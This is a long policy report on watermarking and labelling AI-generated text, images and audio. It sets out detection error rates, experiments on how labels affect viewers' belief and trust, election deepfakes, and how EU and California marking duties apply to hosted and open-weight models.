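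In these tests, the watermark did not measurably worsen the prose. On both models, it changed perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text looks to a language model, by an average of 0.3%. On Llama, changing the starting point alone changed perplexity by 1.5%. In a blind comparison of marked and unmarked answers, another AI model rated most pairs as ties and showed no meaningful preference in the rest.

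The team also gave the models 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. On Gemma, 61.8% of the marked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of the unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of the marked programs passed, against 63.8% of the unmarked ones. This loss of about three percentage points is probably not due to chance, and its margin of error extends slightly past five points, the limit the team had set in advance for treating the results as equivalent.

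Detection was much less impressive. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked answers, the detector found the mark in 39% of 200-token prose passages on both models. At 400 tokens, it found the mark in 59% of passages on Gemma and 56% on Llama. Detection in code was close to chance. When the detector scored one marked and one unmarked program, the marked one scored higher only 55% to 57% of the time. At least a quarter of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the mark.

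The detector's failure on code matters little legally if courts accept the European Commission's Guidelines, which exempt source code from marking. Its failure on prose is more serious, because the EU's Code of Practice requires watermarks in text longer than 200 tokens, and the detector missed 61% of marked passages at that length. A chatbot's plain text also has no signed metadata that could identify it when the detector misses the watermark.

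These figures describe the public method, not any company's product. The tests used English prompts, the default setting and a simple detector that averages the scores. A company could get better results with the stronger setting or with a detector trained for the task, which Google also supplies, but no company has disclosed how it calibrates its own detector.

### Flagged texts and false accusations

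The share of flagged texts that carry a mark depends on how many of the texts checked are marked, as well as on the detector's error rates. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore does not mean that 99% of flagged texts are marked. Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 letters of about 150 words (200 tokens) each, and a chatbot that watermarks its text wrote 2,000 of them. A detector that performed as in the tests would correctly flag 39% of those 2,000, or 780, and wrongly flag 1% of the other 8,000, or 80. The table compares this newspaper with one that receives only 200 marked letters.

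| Result for 10,000 letters | 2,000 marked | 200 marked |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 780 | 78 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Marked but missed | 1,220 | 122 |
| Share of flagged letters that carry a mark | 91% | 44% |

At the first newspaper, a flagged letter very probably carries a mark, but 80 people could still face a false accusation. At the second, most of the accusations would be false, even though the detector is the same.

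A clean result is also only weak evidence that a letter is unmarked. The first newspaper's detector would pass 9,140 letters, of which 1,220 carry the mark, so a clean result lowers the chance that a letter is marked from 20% to about 13%.

A stricter threshold would protect more honest writers but miss even more marked letters. To address this, Google's public detector uses two thresholds and reports "uncertain" for scores between them. Given these error rates, a law can reasonably require a company to watermark text, but a newspaper, school or court should not penalise a writer solely because one letter was flagged. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI gave the number of false accusations as a reason for withholding a text watermark it had already built.

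### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced its text watermark in a help article on 10 August 2026, and the press reported it the next day (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images*, 2026). Within a week, a program said to remove the watermark had more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. On 14 August, after some users had protested, Anthropic explained that Claude used a version of SynthID-Text. It said it would apply the watermark worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. An EU rule therefore changed how Claude writes for people in countries with no such law.

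Anthropic said that its marking added no hidden characters and used no extra tokens, which customers would have to pay for. This was easy to check, and Nemecek and colleagues report that outside inspection so far supports it. For its claim that quality does not suffer, Anthropic cited internal tests and Google's comparison of user ratings for marked and unmarked Gemini answers. That comparison covered nearly 20 million live responses and found no difference, but Google ran it and published only overall results. The evidence on prose favours Anthropic's claim, but it comes from another company's product and from open-weight models.

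Anthropic also acknowledged that a watermark shows only that Claude probably had a part in producing the text. If Claude corrects the punctuation in a person's essay, it may choose too few words for the watermark to be detected. If it translates the same essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though the ideas are the person's own. Someone who treats the watermark as proof of authorship would therefore accuse a writer who used Claude for translation but not one who used it to correct punctuation.

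By early December 2026, Anthropic had extended the watermark to many models released before August. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models but warns that six of the older ones may not mark text reliably when customers change certain settings. For a regulator, this shows that a model can support watermarking and still produce some text without a reliable mark.

Anthropic promised a detection service in August, but by December it was still in private preview. Regulators, journalists, researchers and some other groups can apply for access, along with certain businesses that need to check their own output. The general public cannot use it, which the EU's Code permits for text. Anthropic offers the public a free checker for files such as images, which carry signed metadata.

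### Signatures and image watermarks

Unlike counting favoured words, checking signed metadata involves no statistical threshold, because the signature either matches the file and its record or does not. Forging a match without the private key is practically impossible.

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, identifies weaknesses in how C2PA uses signatures. C2PA records often exceed 10 kilobytes, and many image-hosting services delete large metadata blocks to save space. The standard also allows signatures based on expired or revoked certificates, which weakens the link between a signature and a trustworthy signer. When the record is stored separately from the file, a user may have to contact a company's server to check it, and the company can then see who is examining which image. Fritz describes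 a smaller alternative called SEAL, which avoids a central service by publishing signers' public keys through the internet's domain name system.

Image watermarks, like text watermarks, rely on statistics, but an image has far more room for a hidden signal. Meta's Pixel Seal hides 256 bits (ones and zeros) in the pixels. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the detector counted the mark as present if it read at least 192 of the 256 bits correctly. Random guessing would get about 128 right, with a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold is eight standard deviations above chance. If the bits read from unmarked images behave like coin tosses, the chance of a false alarm is less than one in a trillion.

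Some image watermarks are added to a finished picture, while others are built into the random pattern that the model turns into an image. A watermark may cause a flaw that shows only across many images, even if each one looks perfect. Fritz gives the example of a watermark that makes a model draw more dogs than cats, and warns that some methods reduce the variety of a model's output. Quality tests therefore need to cover large sets of images as well as single ones.

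Video watermarks must also survive re-encoding, cropping and changes in colour. Developers often simulate this damage during training so that the detector learns to read a degraded signal. But none of the image or video techniques that Fritz examined was a complete solution in every context. Souverain likewise found that no method for text met all four of the EU's tests.

Image watermarks generally survive routine editing, but deliberate attacks can remove them. The winning entry in a 2024 research competition removed several kinds while keeping the pictures' quality high. A thorough rewrite can defeat a text watermark, and a theoretical result shows that, under certain assumptions about the attacker's abilities, no text watermark that preserves quality can resist every attack. Marks can therefore inform people about most content that honest users share, but they are weak protection against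 a skilled deceiver.

### Conflicting and forged marks

When content carries two kinds of marks, they can contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues showed that an AI-generated image can have a valid signed record that mentions only human editing, while a watermark in its pixels identifies it as AI-generated. Each mark passes its own check, and C2PA does not require signers to disclose the use of AI.

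California's AB 853 requires the platforms it covers to display standard provenance data from January 2027. A platform that read only the signed record could give a fake an official-looking history, telling viewers that a person had edited the picture while missing the evidence of its AI origin in the pixels.

The researchers propose reading both marks and reporting any contradiction. Their joint check correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or degraded in the way a screenshot would. However, they knew which watermark to look for and had its detector. A platform would need access to detectors from many companies. The researchers knew of no verification system in use that compared the two marks.

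A forged mark does the opposite harm by making authentic content look artificial. A politician caught on a genuine recording would benefit if an ally added a convincing AI watermark to it. According to Fritz, some forgery techniques do not require the secret key. Fritz also says that making a watermark more robust can make misuse easier, because a watermark that tolerates small edits may still look valid after someone has changed the content in a way that matters. Fritz suggests using a strict watermark for secure verification and a more tolerant one for general detection.

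The European Commission's Code requires detection results to show, where technically feasible, whether they come from metadata, a watermark or another method. A user who sees that one company's two marks disagree has a reason to investigate, but the Code does not specify which mark should prevail.

### Languages and voices

The EU's marking duty applies in a market with 24 official languages, but most published tests of text watermarks use English. Nemecek and colleagues' review of who gets flagged covered seven widely used watermark benchmarks for text, images, video and audio. Only the audio benchmark, AudioMarkBench, compared results across languages or groups of people.

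Language can affect detection even when the meaning is the same. Many models represent a common English word with one token but break words in other scripts into several fragments, which changes how much evidence a passage gives the detector. Translation is a harder test, and in one study of text watermarks, detection fell almost to chance after researchers translated the marked text. A detector may therefore find no mark in a translated political speech even though AI wrote the original.

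Besides the false alarms in women's speech, AudioMarkBench found unusual rates of missed marks in Georgian and Esperanto. The results varied with the watermark and with how the testers altered the recordings. The reviewers knew of no published test of whether detection of image watermarks varies with the people or artistic traditions shown in the images.

A company could equalise false alarms by setting a separate threshold for each group, but it would first have to work out which group a writer or speaker belonged to. Asking for that information would be intrusive when someone only wants to check a file. The reviewers instead want testers to report both kinds of error separately for each language and group, at fixed thresholds and with sample sizes. An average can hide differences between groups, and the two errors need separate figures because a false alarm harms the author, while a missed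 mark harms the audience.

### How many providers mark their output

Even an excellent watermark is useless if providers don't apply it. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU duty applied. They made at least two images with each, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, and searched the files, the companies' documentation and any available code for marks.

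Researchers found machine-readable marks in 19 of 50 systems (38%), though some marked only part of their output. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks, including one that used both. Of the companies that built and ran their own models, eight out of ten marked images, the highest share of any group. When another company built a product on the same model, the developer's mark was often missing. The true share of systems with marks may be higher, because the researchers could have missed private watermarks for which no detector was available.

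Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems put one on the image, and five of those let users remove it, sometimes by paying for a subscription. The researchers therefore counted only 8% of the systems as having adequate deepfake labels. A company that charges users to remove its label has a commercial reason not to make the label permanent.

In August 2026, after the first duties took effect, Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS audited 13 companies whose traffic exceeded California's threshold at the time, including Google, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. They found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every image made by its own company's generator.

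The results show a poor start in California but do not show how many companies met the EU's later deadline of 2 December. They also suggest that regulators should test the whole service, from generating a file to checking it with the provider's detector, because the detector can miss the provider's own mark.

### What "robust" could mean in law

Article 50(2) requires marks to be robust and reliable but does not specify how to measure either quality, so a regulator who wanted to fine a company for a weak watermark would first have to explain where the threshold lies. In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) looked for an answer in existing international standards. The standards they examined cover AI management, system trustworthiness and bias measurement, but none sets a test for marks on AI output.

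The Code does not set a passing score either, and its glossary describes the error rate as the probability of misclassifying content as AI-generated. Read literally, that counts only false alarms, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of zero. This is presumably unintended, since the Code's rule on reliability also covers how accurately the detector finds marks, but a binding standard would need to limit both false alarms and missed marks.

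As Fritz explains, a watermark is robust only in relation to particular alterations and to an attacker with particular abilities. A testable rule would therefore have to specify:

- the type and length of the content, and the languages it covers
- the alterations, and how severe each one is
- the highest acceptable false-positive rate
- the lowest acceptable detection rate after each alteration

A rule for photographs might require a detector to find the mark in 95% of marked images after a 10% crop, while wrongly flagging no more than one unmarked image in 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, but a laboratory could test whether a detector meets them. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was below one in 1,000, the laboratory would need to check about 3,000 unmarked images with no false alarms.

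The same 95% requirement would be unrealistic for short text. In tests, SynthID-Text's detector fell far short of it even with 400 tokens of text and a higher false-positive rate allowed. Regulators could accept a lower detection rate for text, require good results only for longer passages, or push companies to use stronger watermarks that somewhat reduce the quality of the text. Souverain notes that the balance between missing marked text and flagging unmarked text is partly a moral choice, which each company currently makes alone.

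Deliberate attacks need a different kind of rule. Since no method is certain to defeat every attacker, a fixed passing score would either be impossible to meet or cover only known attacks. A more sensible rule would require regular tests by independent experts, prompt repairs and reports to the regulator. The Code makes using independent experts in such tests optional.

Some body must also be responsible for shared tests. Nemecek and colleagues note that existing test suites differ in text lengths, alterations and false-positive rates, so a watermark could pass one and fail another. According to the Code, the EU's AI Office may endorse common benchmarks. Signatories also commit to giving regulators access to their marking and detection systems on a reasoned request, which partly answers the complaint that nobody outside the companies can check them. With that access, a regulator could itself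 repeat the 500-prompt test on Claude or Gemini.

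## What labels do to readers and viewers

Even if a detector finds the mark and a platform turns it into a label, the label still has to change what viewers think. Election statutes and marking mandates are both based on the assumption that it will, and that people are safer from content they know is artificial. This requires viewers to notice the label, believe false content less and be less persuaded by it, without becoming too trusting of unlabelled content. Experiments give fairly good evidence that labels reduce belief in fakes, but much weaker evidence that they stop content from persuading people.

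### Noticing the label

Before the 2024 election, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested the labels that Michigan and Florida require. About a thousand people watched advertisements for fictional candidates, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Scott Brennen, who led the study, says in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that many viewers did not notice the labels. Michigan's wording calls a video "manipulated by technical means" without mentioning AI, and people who saw it generally guessed that the maker had used ordinary video editing.

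The American Association of Political Consultants, whose members have to comply with these laws, tested disclaimers through its foundation. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that many viewers missed the disclaimer in small type, while larger type measurably reduced their trust. A campaign that wants to comply while losing the least trust will therefore choose the smallest lettering the law permits. AB 2839's rule on letter size addressed this problem, though the judge found that it went too far.

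Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 adults in the UK a news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI-generated image, and labelled some of the AI-generated images. Readers remembered the picture's origin poorly afterwards, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. The labels did little to correct these mistakes.

### Believing the content

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 in which 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading. Some people saw the post with no label, and others saw it with one of several labels. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

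In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. These drops would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to roughly its 44th and 39th percentiles, respectively. In the second experiment, a label that disclosed the use of AI and also warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. A plain "AI-generated" label had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

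A German experiment did not find that adding a warning to an AI disclosure reduces belief in the pictured event any further. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts each, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. The label "AI-generated" reduced belief that the event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" reduced it by 0.28. The text beside both labels disclosed the use of AI, so the study can't show how a warning would work alone.

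Lower belief protects people only when the content is false. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so their results don't show how a label affects belief in a true story with an AI-made illustration. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge true and false claims paired with AI-made or human-made images. One group saw no labels, a second saw accurate labels, and a third saw labels with some errors, as happens on real platforms.

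The labels helped people slightly in rejecting false claims beside AI images, which they did 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people in the labelled groups were worse at recognising true claims beside AI images and more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41 on a standard measure of this ability, where zero means guessing, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels, a difference that is only just statistically significant. About three-quarters of the participants still wanted AI labels on real social media.

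Labels on text can have the same fault. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found in experiments with 4,976 people that the label lowered a headline's perceived accuracy whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. Readers assumed that AI had written the labeled headlines entirely by itself. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, however, cite a similar study of articles in which labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 participants in which the label made misinformation in science posts seem more credible and correct information less credible.

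### Being persuaded

A reader can doubt a message's source and still accept its argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by an OpenAI model in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

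On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was almost the same whether or not readers saw the AI label, with a difference of 0.11 points and a margin of error of just under two points either way. Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed that AI was the author, so disbelief does not explain why the label made so little difference.

This label flattered the model by calling it an expert, and the researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views. A bare "AI" icon, or a label on a personal story rather than a reasoned argument, might have more effect. But *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of UK adults, likewise found that a label lowered perceived accuracy without significantly changing support for the policy described. This response can be reasonable, since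 an argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. Laws requiring labels on AI text will probably do little to make political propaganda less persuasive.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* that a recorded confession influences many viewers even when they know it is fake. Their participants watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe, or a fictional vegan influencer admit to eating meat. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with the same script. Some participants in each group first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, which was false for those who then saw the real recording. The table gives the share of viewers in the second and third of the three experiments who judged the person guilty because of the video.

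| Video | No warning | Warning that it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real recording | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real recording | 83.3% | 78.9% |

The warning considerably reduced the deepfakes' influence, but about half of the warned viewers still relied on them. When noise covered the official's confession, only 10.4% of viewers judged him guilty. In the first experiment, 54% of the viewers who said they knew the video was fake still used it to find the official guilty, so disbelief in the warning does not explain why the video continued to influence them.

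These groups had only 34 to 60 people each, and the whole scenario was invented. Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that some viewers may have treated the video as part of a story they had to judge. However, Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes another study with a similar result. Deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted even when viewers suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not repair all the damage.

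Video may not be uniquely dangerous. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared homemade political deepfakes with the same misinformation in text and synthetic audio in an experiment with 443 people. The deepfakes planted false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text. This weakens the reasoning behind the US election statutes that cover recordings but not written text.

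### The cost of complying

Legislators require labels on deceptive attack advertisements mainly to protect the politician under attack. In the NYU experiment, the label left viewers' opinion of that politician unchanged and lowered their opinion of the attacker. The drop was small and came from viewers who shared the attacker's party or saw no party named. Viewers from the other party already rated the attacker so low that the label could hardly lower their opinion further.

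Such a penalty is reasonable if the advertisement deceives people, but Florida's label applies to any use of generative AI. When the consultants' foundation added a disclaimer to a mock mayoral advertisement made without any AI, viewers trusted that version less too. A candidate who obeys the law therefore loses trust that a candidate who ignores it keeps, at least until someone complains.

Evidence is mixed on whether people penalise content or its makers when they know AI was used. In an experiment with 1,985 people, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that voters disapproved of deceptive AI use but did not withdraw support from the party involved. TV Technology's *Study* reports an industry test of commercial advertising with 900 Americans, in which all four kinds of label raised awareness of AI and none hurt the advertisement's performance. But *Drowning in AI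 Slop* (2026) cites studies in which people engaged less with labelled social media posts, and warns that this could discourage disclosure. Automatic marking by the AI provider reduces this problem because campaigns no longer have to volunteer the information, although a campaign may still strip the mark.

### Trust in unlabelled content

When only some false items carry a warning, people may find the items without one more credible, which psychologists call the implied-truth effect. Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 with fact-checkers' warnings on headlines. In their first experiment, as reported by Pawelczyk and colleagues, warnings lowered belief in flagged headlines by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unflagged ones by about 0.011. Explaining the labelling policy to participants does not remove the effect, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence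 That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

In their own experiment, Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled three of the six AI images that each person in the labelled groups saw. On the same scale, belief in labelled images fell by about 0.09, while belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019. FIRE and Becker were right about the direction of this effect, which was part of the case for removing California's visible-label option. But the increase was statistically significant only for authentic photographs, which deserve more trust. For unlabelled AI images, it was 0.011 and could have been due to chance. The study was too small to establish whether the effect differs between the two kinds of image.

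Even a small increase could matter, because unlabelled fakes may far outnumber labelled ones. If belief in each unlabelled fake rises by 0.019, about five of them cancel the benefit of labelling one. Labels would then reduce total belief in fakes if platforms labelled a third of AI posts, the share auditors found in October 2025, but would slightly increase it at Instagram's later rate of one in seven. With the lower estimate of 0.011, labels would help in both cases. This rough calculation treats all fakes as equally harmful and assumes that the increase stays the same regardless of how many posts are labelled.

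The results from Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest a risk that viewers who learn to rely on AI labels will put more trust in misleading posts without one, even when the labels are accurate. Better detection would not fix this, because a post can mislead without using AI. A genuine photograph of an old riot with a false caption, for example, has no AI mark for a platform to find.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

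Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as a deepfake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for this effect in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. When people read about a scandal, the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation cut opposition by 10 to 12 percentage points, to about a third, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. When people watched the scandal on video, the claim made no significant difference. In another experiment, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

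Fears of a liar's dividend began with deepfakes, so the result for video was reassuring. Later evidence is mixed. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, a false warning made some viewers doubt the real recording, but it had no significant effect on doubt in the influencer experiment. Brookings suggests that such false claims might become more effective as people learn more about deepfakes.

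General warnings can make people more doubtful without improving their judgement. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports an experiment in which participants learned that at least one of the videos they would see was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and no other video, and nearly half selected more than one. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a general reminder about deepfakes made viewers less sure of an official's guilt without making them think the video was fake, and they advise against such reminders. Unlike a general warning, a label based on a detected mark at least refers to a particular file.

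### Deepfakes in the 2024 and 2026 elections

The benefit of labels also depends on how often deepfakes mislead voters. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) write that AI did not have the catastrophic effect on the 2024 US election that many had predicted, but they thought the data too limited for a firm conclusion. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, their search found just 71 examples.

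Counts of AI content vary enormously with the method. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) cite an estimate that AI made roughly 12% of the images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 presidential election. That figure covers all AI images, whether or not they deceived anyone. They also mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake advertisement for his defeat, a claim that is very hard to prove or disprove.

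Gueorguieva and colleagues ran AI detectors on website text, X posts, emails and images from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. AI content rose significantly over the period, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Overall, candidates in states with deepfake laws did not use measurably less of it, though they used modestly less in federal races.

The campaigns may not have broken the law, since most of the statutes cover only deceptive content and a candidate's biography written by a chatbot may be accurate. Detectors also make mistakes. But the finding weakens any hope that deepfake laws would encourage campaigns to disclose AI use more generally.

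In a March 2026 poll, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). The Wesleyan Media Project's totals show that advertisers spent heavily on AI-made political advertisements, but not whether those advertisements deceived voters. Some prominent examples were too absurd to be mistaken for real footage. In June, a group announced a Texas advertisement in which an AI copy of the politician James Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things". A label would tell viewers little that they couldn't see for themselves. The advertisement might still change opinions through ridicule, as a hostile cartoon can.

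### Labels for origin and labels for deception

Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* points out that content made with AI can be accurate and that content made without it can mislead. A label about origin therefore doesn't show whether an event happened, yet many viewers use it to judge that. Neutral wording does not solve the problem, because people distrusted true claims even beside a plain AI label.

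Providers can record content's origin in a hidden mark, but a visible warning about deception should come from someone who knows what is false, such as the campaign that made the clip or a fact-checker who has investigated it. Michigan's label gives this kind of warning, telling viewers that the speech or conduct shown did not occur. For harmless content, a visible label could at least describe what the AI did, such as cleaning up a voice, so that people don't assume it made everything.

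American legislators face a conflict between clarity and legal safety. The label "AI-generated" is easier to defend in court than "manipulated", but viewers tend to infer more from it than it means. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe an October 2026 proposal from Representative Shontel Brown that would require simulated or altered recordings of candidates to carry an "AI Disclaimer" statement or an "AI" symbol. The proposal would keep the older laws' focus on candidates, but its labels would inform voters only about the technology.

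### Marks for investigators

Supporters of marking can reply that marks are useful even if labels don't affect viewers. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that researchers looking for AI content in Meta's and Google's advertising archives had to search by hand, because they had no automated way to find digitally altered material. With marks and access to detectors, they could count much of this content automatically. Election boards, which often lack the expertise to monitor new technology, could do the same. A journalist could trace a suspicious recording to a particular generator before the vote, and a platform could use the mark to find other copies.

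None of these uses depends on how voters react to a label. Schiff and colleagues' fact-checking result also suggests a use for signed photographs and recordings, since a camera's signature could help a fact-checker quickly rebut a false claim that one is a deepfake. This argument supports hidden marks and accessible detectors much better than visible labels on everything.

### A field experiment on labels

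Most of these experiments asked people to judge a few posts in an online survey, soon after seeing a label and with nothing at stake. A large platform could provide better evidence by varying its labels at random during a real election campaign. Because friends share posts with one another, it should assign whole communities of users to one of three versions:

- The platform shows no AI labels of its own.
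- The platform puts "AI-generated" on posts in which it detects a mark.
- The platform shows a warning only on posts that fact-checkers have found deceptive.

In the version with AI labels, the platform should also vary the share of marked posts that it labels, from about a third to nearly all, to measure how incomplete labelling affects trust in posts without labels. Researchers would record what people shared. A week later, they would ask those people about the candidates and about specific true and false claims, including false claims attached to real photographs.

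The increase in belief that Pawelczyk and colleagues found for unlabelled images was 0.057 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 4,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small if each person gave one answer, and more if it assigned whole communities to groups. A large platform could easily run an experiment of that size, but it should exclude fakes about how, when or where to vote, because people who weren't warned about those could lose their chance to vote.

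Such a trial will be difficult to run in California after January 2027, when large platforms must show provenance data to everyone. The AI Act lets platforms choose whether to show it, so a national election in an EU country would be a better setting, although users there would still see the labels that deployers add to their own deepfakes. If AI labels reduced belief in false claims without reducing belief in true ones, legislators would have good grounds to require them. If only fact-checkers' warnings did so, legislators should keep marks hidden and give fact-checkers the tools to read them.

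## Whether the duties can reach open-weight models

A fact-checker can read a hidden mark only if the generator added one. The provider of a hosted service controls whether its output is marked, but a person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can switch the marking off.

Someone could clone the voice of a candidate for governor from samples of real speech and, two days before the vote, release a 20-second recording in which the candidate seems to withdraw from the race. Politicians have a great deal of material online, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that people become easier to imitate the more they have. Whether anyone has to mark this recording, and whether that duty can be enforced, depends largely on the software that produced it.

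### The clip on a hosted service

Suppose first that the clip comes from a commercial voice-cloning website. The user uploads a few of the candidate's speeches, types a script and downloads a finished file.

Both the EU and California require the provider to mark the file. The European Commission lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that need a mark, so the provider cannot treat the clip as standard editing. The provider can comply fairly easily because its own computers produce the file and can mark it before the user receives it. The provider can also refuse to clone a candidate's voice.

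A regulator can find this provider, buy a subscription, make a test clip and check it for marks. The user may be traceable too, if the mark contains an identifier that the provider can match to an account. Under EU law, a consultant working for a rival campaign would also have to label the clip, while a supporter acting alone would not.

### The same clip on a private computer

Now suppose the user downloads an open-weight voice model and makes the clip at home. A developer trained the model and published its weights, and a website hosts the files. The user can run the model through a simple desktop app, perhaps written by a volunteer, or with a short program of their own.

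| | Hosted service | Desktop app built on an open model | Weights run with the user's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark the clip in the EU | The service's provider | The app's maker | Probably nobody, if a private person does this for personal ends |
| Who must mark it in California | The service's provider | The app's maker and probably the model's developer, where feasible | Probably the model's developer, where feasible |
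| Who controls the marking step | The provider | The app's maker, until the user alters the app | The user |
| Whom an investigator can find | The provider and often the user | The app's maker, but rarely the user | The developer and the host, but rarely the user |

When a user runs an open-weight model directly, the developer and the host of the weights are easy to identify but have no control over the clip the user makes. The user is hard to identify, because running the model requires no account and no company logs the request. A platform that receives the file will find no mark in it, so requiring it to display provenance data won't help the listener.

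Organisations have less freedom than private users. According to the European Commission, a company that develops a generative system in-house and uses it to make deepfakes is both a provider and a deployer. A political party that built its own voice tool from downloaded weights would therefore have to both mark and label any deepfake clip it made with the tool. If it did neither, an investigator would still need evidence linking the party to the clip, perhaps from a former employee or a seized computer.

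### Components and systems in the EU

The EU has this gap because Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to their separate parts. The European Commission exempts free and open-source software, data, models and tools that people can build into a system, as long as they do not amount to one "in part or in whole". A file of weights cannot produce audio until someone adds code that loads the weights, feeds them a script and turns the resulting numbers into sound.

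That leaves open how much code a developer can publish with the weights before the package becomes a system. Many developers include a short demonstration program, but a ready-to-use app with a text box and a "generate" button looks much more like a system. A developer who wants to avoid the duty therefore has a reason to let someone else build the app.

An app's maker may rely on a mark that the developer built into the model, but remains responsible for meeting Article 50. If the mark fails, the regulator can pursue the app's maker. The maker must also ensure that a detector is available. A volunteer who makes an app will find it easier to comply when the model's developer supplies both the mark and the detector.

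The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", to reduce such risks. The European Commission says only that marking "may" form part of how they do so "where appropriate". This could apply to a developer who releases only weights, but a small voice-cloning model is unlikely to belong to the class.

The AI Act also excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university laboratory can therefore generate unmarked voice clones to study how well listeners recognise them. The exclusion ends if the laboratory puts the system into service for other purposes.

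### How the EU Code dropped marks in open weights

The EU's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) tried to close the gap by placing a duty on the developer. It proposed that signatories releasing open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training. The supporter making a clip at home would then get marked audio without running separate marking software.

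This requirement disappeared three months later, when *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) made voluntary any measures that went beyond the AI Act's obligations. The difficulty was legal, because a code that helps companies comply with Article 50 can hardly impose a duty on developers to whom Article 50 does not apply.

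The final Code, which the European Commission published in June 2026, keeps the voluntary approach. The table compares the three versions.

| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in open-weight models | Compulsory for signatories, encoded in the weights | No separate rule; marking at model level encouraged | No separate rule; watermarking at model level encouraged |
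| Telling users not to remove marks | A prohibition in the terms or documentation | For open licences, a notice of this "requirement" in the documentation is enough | For open licences, a notice of this "best practice" is enough, and it concerns metadata only |
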